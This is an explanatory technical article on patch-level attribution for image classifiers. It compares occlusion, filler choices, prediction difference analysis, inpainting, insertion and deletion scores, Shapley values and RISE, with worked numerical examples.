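# Contrastive attribution for image patches using two reference inputs

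## What is compared when a patch is scored

Contrastive attribution estimates how much one region of an image affects a classifier's output. The method runs the classifier on two inputs, such as a photograph and the same photograph with a grey square over one region, and scores the region by the difference between the two outputs. Researchers use these scores to find out whether a model that labels a photograph "car" responds to the car or to the road under it. Several groups have built methods on this comparison, and no single algorithm is standard. The methods differ mainly in the choice of the second input.

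### The classifier and its outputs

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and gives out one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "crow" or "magpie". These raw numbers go by the name of logits. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. A function named the softmax turns the logits into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

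The softmax denominator includes every class, so the probability of a class can change while its own logit stays the same. Suppose a photograph shows a cat next to a dog, with a logit of 2 for each and far lower logits for every other class. The probability of "cat" is 0.50. If a grey square over the dog's head lowers the "dog" logit to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88, although its logit is still 2.

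Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when generating images typical of a class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' logits. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses logits for the same reason. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, use probabilities instead, because they are bounded and easier to interpret. That is a fair reason, but a score based on probabilities can reflect a patch's effect on a rival class.

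A patch is a small region of the image that receives a single score. Patches are part of the architecture of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how the model cuts the image into squares of fixed size, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and takes each square as one input token. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. Convolutional networks, the older type, have no such units, so scoring patches there requires laying a grid over the image. A patch's attribution score measures its share in the output. A heatmap of these scores drawn over the image is called a saliency map.

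### Gradients and occlusion

One of the earliest scores for neural image classifiers comes from Simonyan and colleagues and uses the gradient. In a linear model, where the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Averaging their magnitudes over the $n_i$ pixels of patch $i$ gives a gradient score:

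$$g_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j \in i}\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The original maps scored single pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that this tends to produce noisy pictures. Averaging over a patch smooths out some of the noise. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for every pixel.

Occlusion is cruder and more direct. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings, and in their examples the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object. Let $x_{i \leftarrow r}$ be the image with some filler $r$ in place of patch $i$. The occlusion score is

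$$o_i = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{i \leftarrow r})$$

A patch's score is positive if removing the patch lowered the class's probability, and negative if removing it raised the probability. Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes one extra run per patch.

The two scores are related. If the filler is almost identical to the patch, then

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x_{i \leftarrow r}) \approx \sum_{j \in i} (x_j - r_j)\,\frac{\partial p_c(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

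so the gradient predicts the effect of a slight alteration. A grey square is rarely a slight alteration. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the difference on simulated data. They trained a network on 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a sum of four terms, three of them plain variables with a weight of 1. The gradient came out close to 1 for those three in case after case, whatever value the variable had. As a measure of sensitivity that is correct, but it gives no idea how much the variable contributed to a particular prediction.

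The gap is widest where the output curve is flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. If $x$ is the visibility of a patch, from 0 (fully covered) to 1 (fully visible), covering the patch takes the output from 0.993 to 0, yet the gradient at full visibility is only 0.034. The patch would look nearly irrelevant by its gradient score, although the whole output depends on it.

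The softmax produces flat stretches of this kind because the derivative of a class probability with respect to its own logit is $p_c(1 - p_c)$, or about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The problem also affects occlusion to some extent. Suppose there are two classes, and covering a patch cuts the winning logit's lead by 1. The winning class's probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982 if the lead was 5, but from 0.62 to 0.38 if the lead was 0.5. The patch therefore scores 0.01 in one image and 0.24 in the other, even though it had the same effect on the logits.

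### Filler and context

Occlusion is one case of a more general score. Let A and B be two inputs that are identical everywhere except in patch $i$. The two-reference score of the patch for class $c$ is

$$s_i = p_c(A) - p_c(B)$$

In occlusion, A is the intact photograph and B is the covered one, but the formula does not require either to be the original image. Anyone computing the score must choose a filler, which replaces the patch in B, and a context, which surrounds the patch in both inputs. A reference input, meaning any input against which the model's output is compared, can supply either. For example, a plain grey image can supply the filler while the photograph remains the context, or it can supply the context, with a single patch of the photograph pasted in.

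A patch's score can depend heavily on the filler. In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.80 for "dog". Covering the patch that contains the dark muzzle with a grey filler lowers the probability to 0.30, while a black filler lowers it to 0.75. The patch therefore scores 0.50 with grey and 0.05 with black. The black square may resemble the muzzle and so remove little that the model was using. Or the grey square may itself lower the probability by adding edges that the model associates with some other class. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

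This also happens with real models. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tried five fillers when scoring regions of satellite radar images for a network that marks flooded ground. Water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch of dry ground with the lowest pixel value makes it resemble flooded ground, and the patch scores high. Filling a patch of water with the background average makes it resemble dry ground instead. In some scenes this completely changed the attribution map, with water supporting the prediction and dry ground counting against it. They conclude that replacing a region destroys one signal and creates another. Scores also shrank as the patches went from 128 pixels across down to 8, since a smaller alteration changes the output less.

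Context can change a score just as much. Sarpong and Commey use the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ as a running example, which can describe two patches that are each visible (1) or covered (0). If patch 1 is visible, covering patch 2 takes the output from 1 to 0, so patch 2 scores 1. If patch 1 is covered, the output is 0 either way, so patch 2 scores 0 even though the filler is the same. A bird classifier might behave like this with an eye and a beak, if neither is enough alone. If the patches are redundant, so that either is enough, the scores reverse, because removing one patch from the full image leaves the output at 1, while adding one to a blank image raises it from 0 to 1.

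The product example also shows that the scores of single patches need not sum to the total difference in output. Covering each patch in turn gives scores of 1 and 1, a total of 2, but the output differs by only 1 between the full image and the blank one. Some designs avoid this by letting A and B differ in more than one patch, then dividing the difference in output between the two whole images among the patches. The best-known example is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the image. It satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all parts sum to the difference in output between the image and the reference.

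### Compared with what?

The question "How important is this patch?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the patch is compared to. Sarpong and Commey list "Compared to what?" as one of five choices that distinguish attribution methods. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, one variable has an average value of 2 and adds its value to the outcome. Its average contribution is 2 relative to a reference of zero and 0 relative to its own mean, and both figures are correct.

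Philosophers have noticed that explanations in general also depend on a comparison. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". The journalist wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than anything else. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social sciences, Miller concludes that people always explain an event relative to another that did not occur, even when nobody mentions it.

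Listeners then have to guess the unstated alternative. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) had 200 people in four groups read the same short stories. Only one group also saw a why-question about each story, and its members picked the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated more strongly with what a separate group thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with the alternative most similar to the actual event (0.62). This weakens the case for the grey square, because someone who wonders why a model output "crow" is more likely to have a magpie in mind than a crow with a grey beak. Still, "Would the output be the same without the beak?" is a sensible question that doesn't require a rival class.

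Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question, and the distinction also applies to attribution. The first kind compares a single case with an imagined alternative, such as why the classifier output "crow" rather than "magpie" for a photograph. A good answer is that the bird lacks a magpie's white colouring. Its beak and feathers are a poor answer because magpies have them too. The second kind compares two actual cases, such as why the classifier output "crow" for one photograph and "magpie" for another. A two-reference score makes the second kind of comparison, with inputs A and B as the two cases. The advantage is that A and B are constructed to differ in only one patch, so any difference in output must come from that patch. The weakness is that the difference may come from the filler placed there.

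The word "contrastive" is therefore ambiguous in this literature. Elisha and colleagues' Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy sorts saliency maps by reference frame and by how broad the class is, from "Why Husky?" to "Why Dog?" The reference frame is pointwise if the map explains one class ("Why Husky?") and contrastive if it explains one class against another ("Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?"). They count integrated gradients as pointwise because it explains only one class, even though it requires a reference image. By the same rule, a grey-square score is pointwise because it compares two inputs without specifying a rival class.

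They also argue that users seldom want to know only why the model chose a class. Miller cites some support from outside image classification: people who used a virtual aviation pilot particularly looked for information about contrast cases.

### Deletion and insertion tests

No one has a correct heatmap to check a method against. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats this as the central difficulty of the field. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that need only the model. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the class probability. If the scores are good, the probability drops sharply early on, and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image without detail and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

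The deletion and insertion tests also need fillers. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started with a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the outline of a region added to a constant canvas can itself influence the classifier. An oval piece of photograph, for example, may be classified as a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts far from it. Critics have found, among other faults, that each test can favour scores that use a reference similar to its own.

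### The main designs

Seven designs cover most of what researchers have done with these comparisons:

- Occlusion covers the patch and keeps the rest of the photograph as context; prediction difference analysis refines it by averaging over many sampled fillers.
- Another approach measures the patch in two contexts, adding it to a blank image and removing it from the full one.
- Black and white images can serve together as references, so that a patch which matches one of them still differs from the other.
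- *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) takes its reference from another class, in the form of a counterfactual version of the input.
- For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares slides that contain a tumour with patches sampled from slides that do not.
- It is also possible to work inside the network, moving the intermediate values that it computes for one patch of the photograph into its run on a blank image.
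- Class contrast keeps to a single image and compares the evidence for two classes.

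## Covering a patch: the image with and without it

Occlusion, the simplest two-reference score, still requires choosing a patch size, a filler and a scale for measuring the drop in class probability. Each choice can change which patches rank highest.

### The sliding grey square

One photograph in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* contains a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network's top label was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest internal response can be a poor guide to what the output depends on.

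The size of the covering square strongly affects the attribution map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject. A very small square removes too little information, since a dog is still easy to recognise with one nostril covered.

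Ancona and colleagues also give an exact link between occlusion and the gradient. Covering one pixel with zero has the same effect as multiplying the pixel's value by its average gradient while it fades to zero. The same holds for a whole patch and any filler $r$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in i} (x_j - r_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j}\Big(x_{i \leftarrow r} + \alpha\,(x - x_{i \leftarrow r})\Big)\, d\alpha$$

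Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (patch covered) to 1 (patch intact). Occlusion works even when the output curve is flat at the intact image, because it averages the slope over all values of $\alpha$, including the steep part that the gradient at the intact image misses. Integrated gradients has the same form but fades in the whole image instead of one patch.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, expand such scores as a series. Write $\delta_j = x_j - r_j$ for the change in pixel $j$. To second order, the occlusion score is

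$$o_i \approx \sum_{j \in i} \delta_j \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j} - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \in i} \sum_{k \in i} \delta_j \delta_k \frac{\partial^2 p_c}{\partial x_j \partial x_k}$$

The terms with $j \neq k$ are interactions between pixels of the same patch. Covering the whole patch at once captures them, but covering its pixels one at a time and adding up the scores leaves them out. A map made with large patches therefore includes interactions that a blurred map made with small patches would miss. Ancona and colleagues saw the effect of these missing terms in all their experiments, where the sum of the single-pixel scores predicted the change in output less well as they removed larger groups of pixels.

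Because of the factor $\delta_j$, a black filler also biases scores against dark patches. It changes white pixels by up to 255 but leaves black pixels unchanged, so a patch of solid black fur scores exactly zero, however much the network relies on it.

### Prediction difference analysis

Instead of the output with a grey square in place, what one would like to know is the output when the content of the patch is unknown. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, estimate this with prediction difference analysis, a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had published in 2008. The earlier work lists three options. One can mark the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow, or retrain the classifier without it, which is hopeless for every patch of an image. The remaining option is to average over the values the feature might have had:

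$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p_c(x_{i \leftarrow v})$$

The sum runs over every possible content $v$ of patch $i$, weighted by how likely that content is given the rest of the image. No one can compute this sum for real photographs, so Zintgraf and colleagues approximate it as follows:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a window of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
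2. Draw new content for the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the border of real pixels between the patch and the edge of the window.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image. Do this for ten draws and average the class probability.
4. Compare the average with the class probability of the intact image, and give the result to every pixel in the patch.
5. Repeat for every patch position. The patches overlap, so a pixel's final score is the mean over all the patches that contained it.

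A simpler version of the second step pastes in content from the same location in other images. It produced maps that were less concentrated on the object. In a photograph of a saxophone, it gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

When the replacement for a covered patch is conditioned on its surroundings, the patch scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from the pixels next to it. A patch of clear sky, for instance, is replaced with more clear sky and scores about zero, even if the network relies on sky to recognise aeroplanes.

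The method is slow. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20, 30 or 70 minutes on a graphics card to process one image, depending on which of three then-current networks they were analysing.

### Weight of evidence

For the comparison in the fourth step, prediction difference analysis uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a class are $p/(1-p)$, and the patch's score is its weight of evidence:

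$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means the patch is evidence for the class, and a negative score means it is evidence against it. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face had positive scores and parts of its body had negative ones. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network treated the body as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice. Because of the softmax, raising the score for "white wolf" lowers the probability of "cockatoo".

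Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, prefer the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, $\log\,[\,p(c \mid x) / p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})\,]$, which information theory calls pointwise mutual information. The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two patches:

| Class probability, intact to covered | Difference | Weight of evidence | Log ratio |
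|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.5 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 0.55 to 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.5 bits | 0.26 bits |

Drops in a class's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.55 to 0.46 have the same plain difference, 0.09. But the first multiplies the combined probability of all other classes by ten, from 0.01 to 0.10, while the second raises it by only a fifth, from 0.45 to 0.54. Odds reflect this change in the other classes, which the log ratio leaves out because it uses only the probability of the class itself.

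With two classes, the log odds are the lead of one logit over the other. The patch that cut the winning logit's lead by 1, and scored 0.01 in one image and 0.24 in another, has a weight of evidence of 1.44 bits in both, so weight of evidence is the better scale for comparing patches across images. But it also inflates changes that few people would care about. A drop in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 scores 3.3 bits, nearly as much as the drop from 0.99 to 0.90.

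Averaging before taking the logarithm also lets a single filler produce a large score. Suppose the intact image has a probability of 0.99, nine of the ten sampled fillers leave it there, and one lowers it to 0.01. The average is 0.89 and the patch scores 3.6 bits, which would be an accident of sampling if that one filler was unusual.

### The out-of-distribution problem

A photograph with a patch covered by grey or noise, both common fillers, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Yi and colleagues tested a network that assigned the correct class to a photograph of a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. They replaced one patch at a time with samples from a normal distribution, as in prediction difference analysis. Replacing a patch on the bird lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing a patch of the background lowered it to 0.16. The background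 patch therefore scores higher than the bird patch, whether the score is the drop in probability (0.28 against 0.25) or the weight of evidence (2.0 bits against 1.7). They attribute the drops to the image having become unnatural, regardless of what the patch had contained.

Larger samples show the same effect as the single photograph. LIME, a popular attribution method, greys out random sets of irregular segments and fits a simple model to the resulting probabilities. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used LIME to make 100,000 altered images from 200 photographs. For about a fifth of these altered images, the network's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a frilly grey-brown mushroom. In one case, greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of a freight car from 0.832 to 0.003,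 even though the freight car was still in view.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but the label changed to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, the errors leaned towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. They call this systematic lean missingness bias. An occlusion map from such a model would show healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

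### Correcting the score

One response is to keep the crude filler and adjust the numbers. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, multiply the class probability of each covered image by an "inlier score" $s_i$ that reflects how natural the image looks:

$$o_i^{+} = p_c(x) - s_i\, p_c(x_{i \leftarrow r})$$

A second network supplies the inlier score $s_i$, based on how closely the covered image resembles its nearest class. This score is 1 for the original photograph and 0 for a fully grey one, and is meant to discount overconfident predictions on unnatural images. In the ptarmigan photograph, however, the filler made the probability too low. If the covered background had an inlier score of 0.5, the correction would raise that patch's score from 0.28 to 0.36. Even a patch with no effect on the output gets a positive score whenever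 $s_i$ is below 1.

The results were mixed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correction improved one network's area on the deletion test from 0.179 to 0.152 (smaller is better) and slightly worsened another's from 0.125 to 0.134. On a second dataset it made both networks' results worse, by 37% and 62%. All four results improved on a modified deletion test, but this is weak support because that test multiplies by the same inlier score. Thirty-nine participants preferred the corrected maps when judging ten images picked from those where the two maps visibly differed. Preference is a doubtful measure because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people favour maps that match their expectations, which may not reflect how the network works.

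Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the logits. They leave the classifier unchanged and add one linear layer that turns its logits $z$ into $Wz + b$, trained so that predictions on masked images match the classifier's prediction on the intact image. With this layer, attribution methods did better at finding regions of a brain scan that were enough to sustain the prediction. The method takes little compute and needs only the model's outputs. Its success suggests that much of the bias is a general shift towards certain classes.

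The correction is coarse for a single patch because it is the same for every image with the same share of masked patches, so it cannot account for a particular patch that causes problems when masked. The layer is also trained to match the prediction for the intact image, even when the mask hides the tumour, so it may learn to undo some real effects along with the false ones.

### Realistic fillers

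The more popular response is to fill the patch with something plausible. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a square across the image as before, but filled it with the output of an inpainter, a network trained to complete photographs with missing regions.

They first checked how well different fillers remove an object. In 1,000 photographs of birds, they filled in the bird's whole outline and ran a classifier. It had recognised 92.3% of the birds in the intact photographs. It still recognised 26.4% after blurring and 13.3% after greying out, presumably because the silhouette remained. Inpainting lowered this to 8.9% and random noise to 4.4%, although noise looks the least natural. A filler can therefore remove evidence well and still be far out of distribution.

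Next they measured how much the class probability changed when they covered a 53 by 53 pixel square outside the object's bounding box. Across 1,000 images, the average change was 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. So at least half of the grey square's effect on the background looks like an artefact. The rest may be real, since networks use backgrounds.

The gains in the quality of the maps were smaller. On ImageNet the deletion area fell from 0.200 to 0.177, where a random map gets 0.208. On Places365, a collection of scenes, it fell from 0.256 to 0.194. A random map gets 0.215 there, so the plain grey square had done worse than chance. Agarwal and Nguyen also drew boxes around the high-scoring regions and counted how often they missed the object. Inpainting cut the error from 41.9% to 39.0%, but a box around the entire image has an error of about 39% too. For the sliding square, then,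 a realistic filler removed much of the harm without making the map a good object finder. (An object finder is also not quite what one wants from a method meant to reveal reliance on the background.)

Yi and colleagues stay closer to prediction difference analysis. They replace its normal distribution with a neural network, PatchSampler, which generates content for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the 24 by 24 pixels around it. They average the class probability over eight samples. In the ptarmigan photograph, replacing background patches this way hardly changed the output, and the high scores moved to the bird. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, PatchSampler gave a lower deletion area than the normal distribution, noise, black or the patch's own mean colour. An inpainter that always returns the same filling did slightly worse than PatchSampler. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of averaging,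 since one filling cannot represent everything the patch might have contained.

Some of their maps showed the classifier relying on features that an object finder would have missed. For the class "swing", the person on the swing scored higher than the swing, and most training photographs of that class show someone riding. For "Band Aid", the high scores fell on the printed brand name. When they erased the letters one at a time in a separate test, the probability dropped sharply after the first couple.

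Researchers have adopted better inpainters as they appeared. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that paint out tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) builds a recent inpainter, LaMa, into LIME and adds a setting that enlarges the masked area. This makes sense because an inpainter could rebuild the object from a sliver left along the edge.

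### What a realistic filler can put back

Realistic fillers typically fail by rebuilding what was covered. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of a freight car with grey, the freight car's probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the same gap, it completed the freight car, and the probability fell less. The resulting lower score is right about whether the network needs the part when the rest of the car is visible, but misleading about whether the network uses the part, because the filler has supplied a substitute. Similarly, if a bird had two identical wings, each would get a low score.

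The filler can also put features in places where they never were. Agarwal and Nguyen took 50 photographs of birds, kept only the bird and had the inpainter fill in the background, and the new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. The results looked natural when they removed the bird and kept the background, the kind of task the inpainter had been trained for. Realistic fillers are therefore safest for small gaps in a mostly intact image, and poorly suited to methods that start from a blank image and add a single patch.

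A generative model can add whole new objects when it fills a larger gap. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to repaint the highest-scoring patches as the network's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the text-to-image model often adds another object to produce the second class. The network's output then changes for a reason unrelated to the patches under test.

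Qiu and colleagues object to generative fillers in general. They argue that a picture can look natural to people and still be out of distribution for the classifier, and that the score then depends on the behavior of a second model. Yi and colleagues had anticipated the second point, replying that anyone can look at the samples and judge their effect. This is feasible for a handful of suspicious patches, but for a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels it would mean looking at 6,272 samples, even without overlapping patches.

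## Adding a patch to a blank image and removing it from the full one

Occlusion gives a low score to each of two identical wings, because covering one leaves the other in view. Adding one wing to a blank image would show that a single wing is enough for the classifier to output "bird". Some methods therefore score each patch twice, once by adding it to a blank image and once by removing it from the full one.

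Let $f(S)$ be the class probability when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible and filler takes the place of the rest. With $U$ for the set of all patches, $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for the blank image and $f(U)$ the output for the full one. The two scores of patch $i$ are

$$I_i = f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing), \qquad D_i = f(U) - f(U \setminus \{i\})$$

The insertion score $I_i$ is the rise in probability when the patch appears alone on the blank image. The deletion score $D_i$ is the occlusion score under another name. (These scores are separate from the insertion and deletion tests, which judge a finished map.)

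### Any Segment Explanation

Hasic and Krivic (2025), in *Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation*, presented a method that uses both scores. It works on segments of irregular shape instead of square patches. Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes the procedure:

1. Two general-purpose networks that outline objects and their parts, Segment Anything Model 1 and 2, divide the image into segments. Any pixels left over form one more segment, the residual.
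2. The classifier runs on each segment alone, placed on an image of zeros, and on the full image with that segment set to zero.
3. The method adds $I_i$ and $D_i$ for each segment, ranks the segments by the sum and shows the top one as the explanation.

The residual segment is a sensible addition. Without it, background that neither network outlines could never rank first, even if the classifier relied on it.

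Hasić wanted a faster and more faithful replacement for EAC, an earlier method that takes its segments from Segment Anything Model 1 alone. EAC replaces the classifier with a simpler linear model and estimates a more expensive score on that. The comparison covered 10,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The areas under the test curves, in percent, were:

| Network | Insertion, new method | Insertion, EAC | Deletion, new method | Deletion, EAC |
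|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 83.4 | 9.0 | 23.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.9 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 73.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion. On these metrics, the new method scored better than EAC in seven of the eight comparisons. It also scored better than six other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, in every comparison. It took 1.6 seconds on average to produce an explanation, compared with 60 seconds for EAC.

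The speed is convincing, but the test results follow partly from the method's design, because ranking by $I_i + D_i$ picks the segment with the best combined result on the first step of each test.

The two methods also segment the image differently, which may account for some of the gain. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tried over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula. They removed pixels from lowest to highest score, then from highest to lowest, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. A larger difference is better. With a square grid, four scoring formulas got between 14.6 and 15.8. The best of these got 18.0 with segments that follow colour boundaries.

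### What the sum hides

Suppose two classifiers each take an image of two patches as input. Both give the class a probability of 0.1 for the blank image and 0.9 for the full one. The first also gives 0.9 when either patch is present alone, while the second needs both patches to reach 0.9.

| Classifier | Blank | One patch | Both patches | $I_i$ | $D_i$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
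| Needs both patches | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sum is 0.8 for every patch of both classifiers, so a map of sums looks the same for both even though they work in opposite ways. The separate scores distinguish them, because a high $I_i$ means that the patch is sufficient and a high $D_i$ means that it is necessary.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark, which has an insertion score of 0.8 and a deletion score of 0. Covering the watermark doesn't affect the output while the horse is visible, but adding it to a picture of an empty field would make the classifier output "horse". People need the insertion score to check the model for shortcuts and the deletion score to tell whether cropping the photograph would change the label. The method already computes both scores, so reporting them together would take no extra computation.

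Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues (2022), in *BOREx*, arrived at the same ranking by another route. Their method refines an existing map by testing square regions, and it compares the image that shows only the square with the image that hides only the square. One reason was that a photograph can contain several goldfish, each of which supports the label. Their comparison differs from the sum only by a constant:

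$$f(\{i\}) - f(U \setminus \{i\}) = I_i + D_i - \big[f(U) - f(\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the same for every patch, so both versions rank the patches in the same order. Neither version can distinguish the two invented classifiers.

### Shapley values and the missing middle

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's earnings among its members. Computing it for image patches means starting from the blank image, adding the patches one at a time in some order, and recording how much each one raises the output. A patch's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output over all possible orders.

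Two patches can be added in only two orders. If patch 1 comes first, it contributes $f(\{1\}) - f(\varnothing)$, its insertion score. If it comes second, it contributes $f(U) - f(\{2\})$, its deletion score. Its Shapley value is therefore half the sum of the two scores, $(I_1 + D_1)/2$. Each patch of the invented classifiers gets 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the classifier's outputs on the full image and the blank one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

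With more patches the equality fails. Let $g_i(k)$ be the average gain from adding patch $i$ when $k$ other patches, chosen at random, are already visible. For $n$ patches, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} g_i(k)$$

The insertion score is $g_i(0)$ and the deletion score is $g_i(n-1)$, so their average ignores all the values of $g_i$ in between. Suppose a classifier with three patches outputs 0.9 if at least two are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Adding one patch to a blank image doesn't change the output, and neither does removing one from the full image. Each patch therefore gets an average of zero, although the three together raise the output by 0.8 and each has a Shapley value of 0.27.

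Even when patches do not interact in the logits, the softmax makes the first and last steps unrepresentative of a patch's average effect. Suppose there are two classes and ten patches, and each patch adds 1 to the logit lead of the class being explained, so the lead rises from −5 for the blank image to 5 for the full one. Every patch then has insertion and deletion scores of 0.011, because the probability curve is nearly flat at both ends. Each patch's Shapley value is 0.099, about nine times as large.

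Scoring sets of patches recovers some of what single patches miss. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, study searches that build up a set $X$ one patch at a time and try to maximise

$$F(X) = f(X) + f(U) - f(U \setminus X)$$

For a single patch, this is the sum $I_i + D_i$ plus a constant. In the example with three patches, $F$ is 0.1 for the empty set and for every single patch, but 1.7 for any pair. All three patches therefore tie at the first step of a search that picks the best patch each time.

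Such a greedy search has a well-known guarantee when the gain from adding a patch never grows as the set gets larger. Gu, Zhang and colleagues prove that $F$ meets this condition only if each patch's gain is constant. Adding a patch to the empty set changes $F$ by the same amount as adding it after all the others, so a gain that never grows in between cannot shrink either. Greedy search still does well in practice, but it rescores every remaining patch after each choice, so the number of runs grows with the square of $n$. PhaseWin discards weak candidates early, which makes the growth roughly linear.

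Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, avoid the blind first step by sampling whole sets of a fixed size. They keep the best sets and draw the next round mainly from patches that occur often in them. Their main experiments use only $f(X)$, the probability with the set visible. This takes one run per candidate instead of two, but it doesn't check whether the set is necessary.

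### Random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues published alongside their insertion and deletion tests, reaches the middle steps by chance. It hides about half of the image at random, runs the classifier and repeats this thousands of times. A patch's score is the mean class probability over the masked images in which the patch is visible:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(S) \mid i \in S\,]$$

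Hiding pixels independently scatters tiny changes over the image, which can disturb a classifier much as adversarial noise does. Petsiuk and colleagues instead hid each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with probability one half, enlarged the grid with smooth transitions between cells, and cropped it at a random offset. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

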